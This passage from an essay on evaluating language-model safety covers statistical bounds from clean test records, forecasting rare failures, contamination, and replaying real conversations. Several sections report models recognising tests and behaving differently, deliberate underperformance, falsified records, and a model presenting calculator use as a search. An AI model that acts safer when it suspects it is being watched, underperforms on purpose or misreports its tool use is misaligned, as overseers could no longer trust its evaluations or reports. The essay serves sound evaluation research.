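Nearly all of these results are about capability, meaning whether a model can get an answer right. The company's discount rule is about what the model tends to do, and a general factor in exam scores is no reason to expect one in how well models obey rules.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models established psychological questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. For 16 of the models, they compared the answers with behaviour on practical tasks. In the sexism task, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. In the racism task, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who were identical except that they described themselves as Black or white. In the moral values task, the models gave advice on everyday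 dilemmas.

Scores on the questionnaires predicted each other much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, and models with higher fairness scores tended to have lower hostile sexism scores. But the scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with behaviour were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave the least prejudiced answers tended to behave worse. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with phrases about warmth and generosity.

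An evaluator who held out one questionnaire at a time would have found that the others partly predicted it, and might have taken this as evidence about behaviour. All the questionnaires ask models to rate blunt opinions, and Jung and colleagues suggest that such statements may trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. The format may also distort the answers. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, one small model kept the same answer on only 19% of the sexism items.

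With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be confidently distinguished from zero, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate positive relationship. It also used only one practical task for each trait. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) criticises earlier work of this kind, including Jung and colleagues', because researchers often had no independent evidence that their behavioural tasks measured the intended trait, or used tasks too similar to questionnaires. A questionnaire can fail to predict results on a task because the task measures the trait poorly.

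Writing questions specially for language models doesn't seem to solve the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 240-item questionnaire based on how such models behave. It gave consistent scores on five traits, but four of them predicted neither how people perceived the models' behaviour nor objective measures of it. The fifth, verbosity, was a partial exception. Direct questions and scenario questions meant to measure the same trait also ranked the models in unrelated ways. Several of the 25 models came from the same families, so they provide less evidence than 25 unrelated models would.

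The small study in *Safety Under Scaffolding* suggested that a model's rank on one safety benchmark may poorly predict its rank on another.

The company's supplier could run the held-out check on behaviour directly. It could try ten kinds of discount attempt on 30 models, predict each model's refusal rate on one kind from its rates on the other nine, and see whether this does better than assuming that every model refuses as often as the typical one. It would have to look at the largest errors as well as the average. Suppose 29 of the models refuse 99% of forged notes and the last refuses 60%. Predicting 99% for all of them gives an average error of only 1.3 points, but the prediction is 39 points too high for the model that the company should not buy.

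## Can a clean record across many kinds of test bound the failure rate?

Suppose the supplier corrects the model, and it then passes every test the company gives it. The company wants to use this clean record to set an upper limit on how often the model will fail. A simple formula gives the limit if the tests are a random sample of real requests. If they are random samples of several kinds of request, the company can still calculate a limit without knowing how common each kind is. But that limit is higher, and it doesn't cover any kind the company left out.

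### The rule of three

A model that fails on a share p of requests will pass n independent random ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. The limit is 1% after 299 clean trials and 0.3% after 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) and credited it to the statistician James Hanley. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death still can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

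If the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one sample in twenty would be clean, so the claim that the rate is below the limit has passed a severe test in Mayo's sense. To say how *probable* it is that the rate is below the limit, the company needs a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a prior based on real information, partly because priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 299 clean trials, someone who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely should be 95% sure that the rate is below 1.0%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard prior meant to express ignorance, the figure is 0.64%. Neither prior uses what the company knows about how often the old model failed.

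The best-known use of this arithmetic is in Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, which asked how far self-driving cars must drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* recounts, showing with 95% confidence that the cars did no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

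The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes while the miles accumulate. Lorenzo Strigini makes this point in a message that Derek Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A developer who updates the software after 200 million miles can't simply add the next 75 million to that total.

### Ten clean kinds

The company has no random sample of next year's requests, but it may be able to sample at random within each kind of test. Suppose it has ten kinds of test and a generator for each. It draws 299 items from each generator, 2,990 in all, and the model passes every one. The company then claims that the model fails on no more than 1% of items of any tested kind.

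If this claim is false, the model has a failure rate above 1% on at least one kind, say forged notes. It would then pass 299 random forged notes less than 5% of the time, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495. The company makes its claim only if all ten kinds are clean, which can't be more likely than forged notes alone being clean, so it will make the claim wrongly at most 5% of the time.

The company doesn't need the usual correction for running ten tests, because it requires all ten kinds to be clean. It would need one if it dropped the kinds with failures and made the claim about the rest, as researchers do when they search twenty measures for one success. If all ten kinds had failure rates just above 1%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one came out clean by luck.

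The limit on each kind is also a limit on any mixture of them. If kind i has failure rate pᵢ and makes up a share wᵢ of real use, then

overall failure rate = Σ wᵢpᵢ ≤ largest pᵢ ≤ 1%

because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The company's earlier figure of 5% depended on its decision to make 100 of its 1,000 tests discount attempts. This limit doesn't depend on any such decision. If discount attempts rise from 1% of messages to 20%, the limit still holds, whereas a random sample of last month's messages would no longer represent the new mixture.

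If the company had instead drawn 2,990 requests at random from real use and the model had passed them all, the limit would have been about 0.1%. The limit from ten kinds is ten times as high because customers might send only the kind of request the model fails most often.

Even rough knowledge of the shares lowers the limit on the overall failure rate. The chance of a clean record on all ten kinds is about e^(−299 × (p₁ + … + p₁₀)), so a clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any set of failure rates that adds up to more than 1%. The overall failure rate is highest when the most common kind has the whole 1%, and it then equals 1% multiplied by that kind's share. If the company knows that no kind makes up more than 30% of requests, its limit falls to 0.3%. If it knows that each makes up exactly a tenth, the limit is 0.1%, as good as a random sample from real use. An analyst who instead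 gave each kind its own limit of 1% and averaged them would still get 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because combining several of its limits compounds their pessimism.

A good model can also easily miss this standard. A model that fails on 0.1% of items of every kind is well within the limit, but it has only a 5% chance of passing all 2,990 tests. To have a 90% chance of a clean record, it would have to fail on no more than about one item in 28,000. The company can make good models more likely to pass by deciding in advance to run 473 trials of each kind and allow one failure in each. This keeps the limit at 1% but requires 1,740 more trials.

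### What the limit leaves out

The trials have to be random within each kind, so the calculation would not apply to 299 forged notes that staff made up themselves.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a generator fills in 30 variations on each of ten templates, and whether the model fails depends only on the template. The 300 passes are then really ten trials, and the limit is 26% instead of 1%. Partial dependence does less damage. Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the number of trials by

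1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 items per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 trials then count as 88, and the limit rises to about 3.4%. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only a rough approximation.

The limit for each kind also applies only to the mixture of cases the generator produces. Suppose 90% of the generated forged notes are in formal English and 10% are careless ones full of mistakes, and the model fails on 5% of the careless notes and none of the others. Its failure rate on the generator's notes is 0.5%, within the limit. If nearly all the notes that customers forge are careless, the real failure rate on forged notes is close to 5%. So the company needs the right mixture within each kind, even though it doesn't need to know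 how common each kind is. It can protect itself by splitting forged notes into two kinds and testing 299 of each, but every such split requires another 299 trials.

Requests of kinds that nobody tested are not covered at all. If customers with two purchases send 2% of requests, the company tested no such requests, and the model fails on every one, the limit on the overall rate becomes

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%

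or about 3%. Two-thirds of that comes from the one missing kind. Running ten times as many trials on the ten tested kinds would lower the limit only to about 2.1%.

### How rare a failure can a clean record rule out?

The rule of three gives a limit for any number of trials, but the limit may be too high to be of use. In an analysis of July 2026, Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculates how far a clean record should shift belief from a riskier hypothesis to a safer one. In the main example, the model's failure rate is p under the riskier hypothesis and half of p under the safer one. The likelihood ratio after n clean trials is

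((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. If these were independent trials, a clean record would favour a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. It would favour a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. A clean record is weak evidence about rare failures because even the riskier model would probably have produced one.

For small p, the ratio is close to e^(−np/2). Suppose an evaluator can run 100,000 trials and wants a clean record to shift the odds by at least a factor of two. Then np/2 must be at least 0.69, so p must be at least 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that no benchmark of that size can provide this evidence for rarer failures, "whatever its prompt diversity".

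The exact boundary depends on how far the evaluator wants to shift the odds and which models she compares. It rises to 4.6 in 100,000 if she wants to shift the odds by a factor of ten. For a factor of two, it falls to 0.7 in 100,000 if she compares the riskier model with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often.

The claim about diversity depends on Kaur's assumption that the trials are approximately independent and that each fails with probability p. Varying the wording of requests can't help if every version is equally unlikely to cause a failure. But evaluators often vary tests to include kinds on which a flawed model would fail far more often than in ordinary use. Suppose the model accepts half of all forged notes, but only one customer in 50,000 forges one. The failure rate in use is 1 in 100,000, below Kaur's boundary, but testing the model on twenty random forged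 notes would almost certainly expose the flaw.

Kaur allows for this in a more general version of the formula. Let q₁ be the probability that a procedure provokes a failure if the riskier hypothesis is true, and q₀ the probability if the safer one is true. After n clean repetitions, the likelihood ratio is

((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ

In an invented example, a campaign by skilled testers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign favours the safer hypothesis by 9 to 1. The ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that if p were 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns would favour that hypothesis by only 7.6 to 1. The procedure must therefore succeed often against unsafe models and much less often against safe ones.

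Kaur warns against counting each prompt in such a campaign as a trial. A tester who sends a hundred messages, basing each on the reply to the last, has run one trial. The evaluator also has to know q₁ and q₀. She can measure q₁ on a model known to have the flaw. The company could have its supplier train a copy to accept forged notes, then see how often the testers catch it, though a deliberate flaw may be easier to catch than an accidental one. q₀ is harder to estimate because she needs a model she already knows is acceptable.

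This exception lets testers rule out a particular rare flaw, but only if somebody already suspects it. Kaur also points out that without an assumption connecting the tests to real use, a clean record puts no upper limit on the real failure rate, because failures could be concentrated in requests that are very rare in the tests but very common in use.

### How common are the kinds nobody has seen?

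In the example with two purchases, the 2% share of untested requests was assumed. With a random sample of real messages, the company can instead estimate the share that belongs to kinds not yet seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the problem as finding the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will have a colour that did not appear in earlier draws.

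The *Good–Turing estimate* is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

where n is the size of the sample. Suppose staff sort 1,000 random messages and find 40 kinds, of which 12 appear only once. The estimated probability that the next message is of a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

This works because the order of a random sample is arbitrary. Of the 1,000 messages, 12 are of a kind that no other message belongs to, so if the messages were shuffled, the chance that the last one would be one of those is 12 in 1,000. Message 1,001 is in nearly the same position, but it is compared with 1,000 other messages instead of 999, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that the mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n. For 1,000 messages, the typical error is therefore no more than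 2.5 percentage points, whatever the population. It is usually much smaller when few kinds appear only once.

In a small sample, one case can change the estimate a lot. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) describe a language model asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Its answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that another answer would have a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% the example takes as the true value. If two meanings had appeared only once, the estimate would have been 13%, and if four had, 27%. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose moving such estimates towards 50%, by more when answers seen once account for more of the observed probability. Here, the adjustment raises the estimate only slightly, to 20.4%.

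A related formula, by Good and Toulmin, predicts how many new kinds will appear if the company reads more messages. If Φₖ is the number of kinds seen exactly k times, and the company plans to read t times as many messages as before, it should expect

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

new kinds. Suppose 12 kinds appeared once, 7 twice and 4 three times. For another 500 messages, t is one half, and the first three terms are 6 − 1.75 + 0.5, so the company should expect about five new kinds. For another 3,000, they are 36 − 63 + 108, and the later terms can swing more wildly still. As Vipulanandan and colleagues note, the formula performs well only until the sample has doubled.

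Both formulas need random draws. The company's original 1,000 tests covered four kinds, with at least 100 tests of each. No kind appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which would mean customers will never bring anything of a new kind. If staff had written one test for each of 1,000 kinds, the estimate would be 100%. Both estimates depend only on how staff wrote the tests, so neither measures how often customers will bring something new.

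The estimate also depends on how finely the staff sort the messages. If they put all complaints together, few kinds will appear only once, but if they separate complaints by product and tone, many will. They should make each kind narrow enough that they think its items can be tested together. If they trust the sorting, they could sample and test all 40 kinds they found. If the model passed 299 random trials of each, its failure rate on requests like last month's would be at most about 1% plus the unseen 1.2%, or 2.2%. This limit is not strict, because the 1.2% is an estimate. The testing would also take 11,960 trials, whereas 1,000 clean trials on the sampled messages would have given a limit of 0.3% for the same month. The extra trials make sense only if the company expects the mixture of kinds to change.

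### Forecasting failures from near misses

A clean record does not show which requests the model handled easily and which it nearly failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each request, they measure the probability that the model will produce a given harmful reply, which can be far from zero even if the model refused when tested. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

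Suppose that among 1,000 requests, the model's failure probability is above 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest 1% and above 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest 0.1%. This tenfold step shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the researchers assume that each further tenfold step shrinks it by another third. The exponent is then 2.67 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000, and 10^(−1.78) is about 1 in 60. The company could therefore expect at least one of 100,000 customers to send a message on which the model fails about one time in 60.

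In practice, they fit a straight line to the ten riskiest requests in the sample. They convert each failure probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for high scores

log(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect such a line.

The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude,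 a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

For most of these forecasts, a failure meant producing one particular sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each request and counted any that contained a telltale keyword as failures. In that experiment, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one request would produce a failure more than half the time.

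All of this assumes the tested requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the "later" requests were the rest of the same collection. Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts between tested and later requests, and that attackers may adapt to the model.

Two later studies tested the method further. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure, with less computation, how often a model gives any harmful reply to a request. They sample replies from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then reweight them to correct for the alteration, so they do not need to choose one harmful sentence in advance. They applied this to 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the highest risks among the other 70%.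 The forecasts were reliable, but the random split left several rewordings of nearly every request in both parts, so the study did not test forecasts on new kinds of request.

The rewordings also show that testing only one version of a request can be misleading. One small model gave a harmful reply about twice in 10,000 attempts when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 45% of the time when asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread".

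Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, obtained worse forecasts on real messages. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For each of eleven models, they used only 44 messages to forecast the highest probability in a large set. At the set size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. This was a harder test than those of Jones and colleagues, who used at least 100 requests. Forecasts from larger samples can also be too high. For a similar score on one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 messages but too high with 5,000.

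Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the straight line can fail if the risks stop following it within the range of the forecast, or if the sample lacks a rare kind of request on which the model does much worse. They built the second problem into a game in which a model has to keep a password secret, and the forecasts were usually too low. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 would contain none about 87% of the time, while a set of 891 would contain at least one about 94% of the time.

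Their remedy is to train the model until the forecasts are accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. A version meant to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic messages. But the training requires large sets of requests like those the model will receive later, including the rare kinds. If a model's results on common requests carry little information about its results on rare ones, no method that uses only common requests can forecast results on the rare ones.

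## What if every test shares a feature that real use lacks?

The company's kinds of test differ in subject, tone and difficulty, but staff wrote all of them and made up the order numbers. Suppose the corrected model looks up the order before it grants a discount. In the tests it never finds one, so it always refuses and has a perfect record, whatever the language or tone and with or without a forged note. When a real customer asks, it finds the order and grants the discount. Another hundred kinds of test wouldn't reveal this fault as long as staff kept making up the order numbers.

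As with the two-purchase flaw, a model could have a perfect record on such tests whether or not it works with real customers. The variance between kinds of test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model could do equally well on every kind of test and still do badly on every kind of real request.

Staff can switch to real order numbers once somebody notices the problem. Two other features that tests may share are harder to remove. The tests may have appeared in the model's training data, and the model may be able to distinguish them from real use.

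### Tests the model has already seen

Suppose the supplier's catalogue and its answers have been on the web for two years. A model trained on the web may have memorised the answers, a problem known as *contamination*. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can still conclude. In his set-up, the developer and the evaluator receive the same random sample of inputs with correct answers, and the developer may train on it. The evaluator sees only the model's outputs on that sample.

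Talwar proves that an evaluator can estimate a model's error rate accurately only if real use is concentrated on a small number of inputs. The proof compares two models that both answer every sampled input correctly. On all other inputs, one is always right and the other is always wrong. The evaluator sees identical outputs from both, so she has to give them the same estimate. But their true error rates differ by u, the probability that a real input lies outside the sample, so her estimate must be wrong by at least u/2 for at least one of them.

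Suppose 60% of customers' messages match nothing in the public tests. The two models then have error rates of 0% and 60%. The safest guess, 30%, is off by 30 points for both. Adding more kinds of test reduces the error in this guess only if the new tests match messages that customers send.

To measure concentration, let aₜ be the probability that a real input falls outside the t most common ones. Talwar calls a distribution *amenable* if aₜ approaches zero as t grows. Every distribution over written messages is amenable in principle, so the speed at which aₜ falls is what matters. If k inputs cover all of real use, an estimate accurate to within α needs roughly k/α² sampled inputs in the worst case, ignoring logarithms, compared with 1/α² when the sample is fresh. The extra factor of k is needed because the model's errors may fall on inputs that are rarer in the sample than in real use.

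When a few questions make up most of real use, contamination does little harm. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot. Many riders will ask how much a monthly pass costs, so the evaluator should include that question even if the training data are full of it. If the model has memorised the right answer, riders will get it. Removing the question to avoid contamination would make the test less like real use.

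Whether the use of a language model is concentrated depends on which inputs count as the same. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30% of prompts to ChatGPT fall into one of 66 tasks. But a model that has memorised the answer to one refund question may get the next one wrong. Treating a whole task as a single case therefore assumes that the task is homogeneous, which the evaluator doesn't know.

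If the evaluator can draw new random inputs and find the correct answers, she has an ordinary random sample, and the usual margins of error apply whatever the distribution. Talwar shows that new inputs without answers can also help if the correct answers follow a sufficiently regular rule. His method uses a *self-corrector*, which infers the correct answer to one input from the model's answers to others. Suppose a question on a public test is the total price of a basket containing a scarf. The model has memorised that total but gets the price of scarves wrong everywhere else. The evaluator can split the basket into two parts at random, ask the model for the price of each, and add the results. The sum will differ from the published total, which exposes the fault even though she has no answer key for either part.

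The trick works because prices add up. Talwar's results cover similarly regular functions, such as whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string is odd. No such rule connects the right reply to one complaint with the right replies to others, so the company would need people to judge the new cases.

Talwar acknowledges that his negative result assumes a very adversarial developer. The theorem shows that good scores on the public tests can't alone guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. It doesn't show that models with good scores usually fail elsewhere, because few suppliers would build a model that is right only on those tests. He also assumes that real use stays the same, so even his fresh samples don't measure how a model will handle next year's requests.

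### Can systems recognise tests?

The company can avoid contamination by writing new tests and keeping them private, but the system may still be able to tell them apart from real use. This ability is called *test recognition*, or evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could sort 746 transcripts into tests (413) and real use (333). A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

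A model that can recognise a test when asked may never otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Researchers therefore also count how often a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published such counts from one stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on tests designed to reveal misbehaviour. The training stage included no tests of this kind and came before any safety training. On tests of capability, the model never mentioned that someone might be testing its conduct.

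Developers now report similar rates in *system cards*, the documents they publish with new models. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a rise from 20% to 80% during training. More recent cards often report a fall from one model to the next, but the newer models don't necessarily recognise fewer tests.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, illustrate the problem with figures from the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic published in a system card:

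| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model mentioned tests much less often but was much better at identifying them. Asking a model afterwards isn't conclusive either, because the question may prompt a suspicion it didn't have while working. Donnelly and colleagues instead tried to detect from a model's internal activity when it recognized a test without saying so. None of the three families of methods they compared did consistently better than chance.

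### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The company's results are misleading only if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Much of the evidence that models do this is correlational. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, examined the models' reasoning in hazardous tasks. The models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of episodes that required a single response, and in 6% of episodes in which they acted repeatedly and saw the results. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of its other episodes.

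The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a danger that looks artificial could both make the model suspicious and be easier to notice. Suspicion also didn't always make the model cautious. In one episode, it reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be the correct behaviour, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

Experiments give better evidence about causes. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note telling each model that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note reduced the bias in almost all the models and made them mention being tested more often. But the note was a much stronger hint than most tests contain, and without it most of the models had shown little clear sign of suspecting a test.

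Other researchers have added thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removed them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes their results as mixed. In the September 2025 work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, these thoughts made models less likely to take covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that such thoughts made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. But Knecht and colleagues found only limited effects on open models that reason before answering.

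A model may have learned how to do well on tests even if it never mentions them. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which training on documents about how evaluations are designed made models appear safer on benchmarks, although the models did not mention being tested.

Thinking about the test doesn't always improve a model's conduct either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied reasoning about how a scenario is graded or overseen, which they call metagaming. On a test for deliberate underperformance, the share of responses with such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between late capability training and release, and the rate of misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On a test of falsifying records, both rates fell sharply after alignment training. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned better reasons for behaving well or had stopped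 stating the old ones.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, therefore treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate questions. A simple formula shows why an evaluator needs both answers. If a model recognises a share s of the tests, and fails at rate f₁ when it recognises a test and f₀ when it doesn't, then

measured failure rate = s × f₁ + (1 − s) × f₀

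Suppose the rate is 24% when the model recognises a test (f₁) and 39% when it doesn't (f₀), and that recognition causes the whole difference. If the model recognises a fifth of the tests, the measured rate is 36%, fairly close to the 39% that users would experience if the model never mistook them for testers. If it recognises every test, the measured rate is 24%. Adding more kinds of test doesn't reduce this error unless the new ones are harder for the model to recognise.

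Evaluators can look for the features that make tests recognisable. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) started from the institute's own everyday sessions with the coding assistant Claude Code. Researchers summarised the tasks from those sessions and ran them again in their testing software. If a model identifies only the second version as a test, it must be responding to something in the surroundings, since the task is nearly the same.

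### Weighting tests by real use

The main reply to the objection is to take the test cases from real use. Software engineers have long had a method for part of this, the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use and is associated with the reliability engineer John Musa. Testers can run each kind in proportion to its share of use, or run the kinds in any proportions and then weight the results by those shares.

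Suppose a model succeeds on 98% of product questions, 90% of refund requests and 60% of complaints, which make up 70%, 25% and 5% of real use respectively. Its overall success rate is

0.70 × 98% + 0.25 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 94.1%

The unweighted average of the three rates is 82.7%, which would be right only if customers sent equal numbers of each. (A bound based on the worst kind, 60%, would need no weights at all.)

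The weighted estimate also has a margin of error. With nᵢ random tests of kind i, success rate pᵢ and share wᵢ, its standard error is

√(Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ)

With 100 tests of each kind, this is about 1.3 percentage points. About 60% of the variance comes from product questions because they have such a large weight, even though the model rarely fails on them. Adding more product questions would therefore improve the estimate most, but engineers looking for failures would learn more from complaints.

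Weighting corrects the proportions of the kinds of request, but it doesn't correct the error caused by a feature that all the tests share. If the model does 10 points worse on every kind of real request than on the matching tests, the weighted estimate is still 94.1% and the true rate is 84.1%. The company has to use real messages as well as real proportions to remove this error.

### Replaying real conversations

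OpenAI has been developing tests built from ChatGPT traffic since at least December 2025. The fullest account is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
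3. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use automated graders to estimate how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool use.

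The replayed conversations resembled real use much more closely than traditional tests did. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify transcripts, labelled 98.9% to 100% of each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", seemed to make the traditional tests easy to identify.

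The predicted rates of misbehaviour were informative but far from exact. Across 60 combinations of release and category, they correlated with the later rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

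Replay did less well against the simple assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it gave the better estimate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
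| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

For harassment and emotional reliance, the previous model's rate would have been a better forecast than replay. Replay was more useful when rates changed a lot, giving the better estimate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers froze their forecasts before they saw the outcomes, but they later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, so they don't treat the final comparison with the older tests as confirmatory.

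The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any difference from its real record had to come mainly from the replay system. Differences from this source accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

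### What the logs leave out

A company launching its first chatbot has no logs of conversations with it. It can use messages that customers sent to human agents, but customers may write differently to a machine. Outside evaluators have a similar problem because they can't see a developer's private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

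That average includes six categories in which errors were about 37 times as large as in the others Sheahan and Carroll tracked. Those six mostly concern models that use tools or carry out longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

Old logs also record old uses, and customers will send new kinds of request once a model can handle them. Williams and colleagues found that, even without a new product, rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. They suggest using the most recent conversations, though changes to the system's instructions make the comparison hard to interpret.

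Replay covers only the next reply. If the new model asks a question that the old one didn't, nobody knows what the customer would have answered. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but the company might still care about a model that gives way only after forty messages.

The earlier replies in a replayed conversation also come from another model. Li and colleagues found that models rate some developers' transcripts as more test-like than others', and that regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove this difference. OpenAI replays conversations between closely related models, so the effect may be small there. It could matter more to an outside evaluator who continues one developer's conversations with another developer's model.

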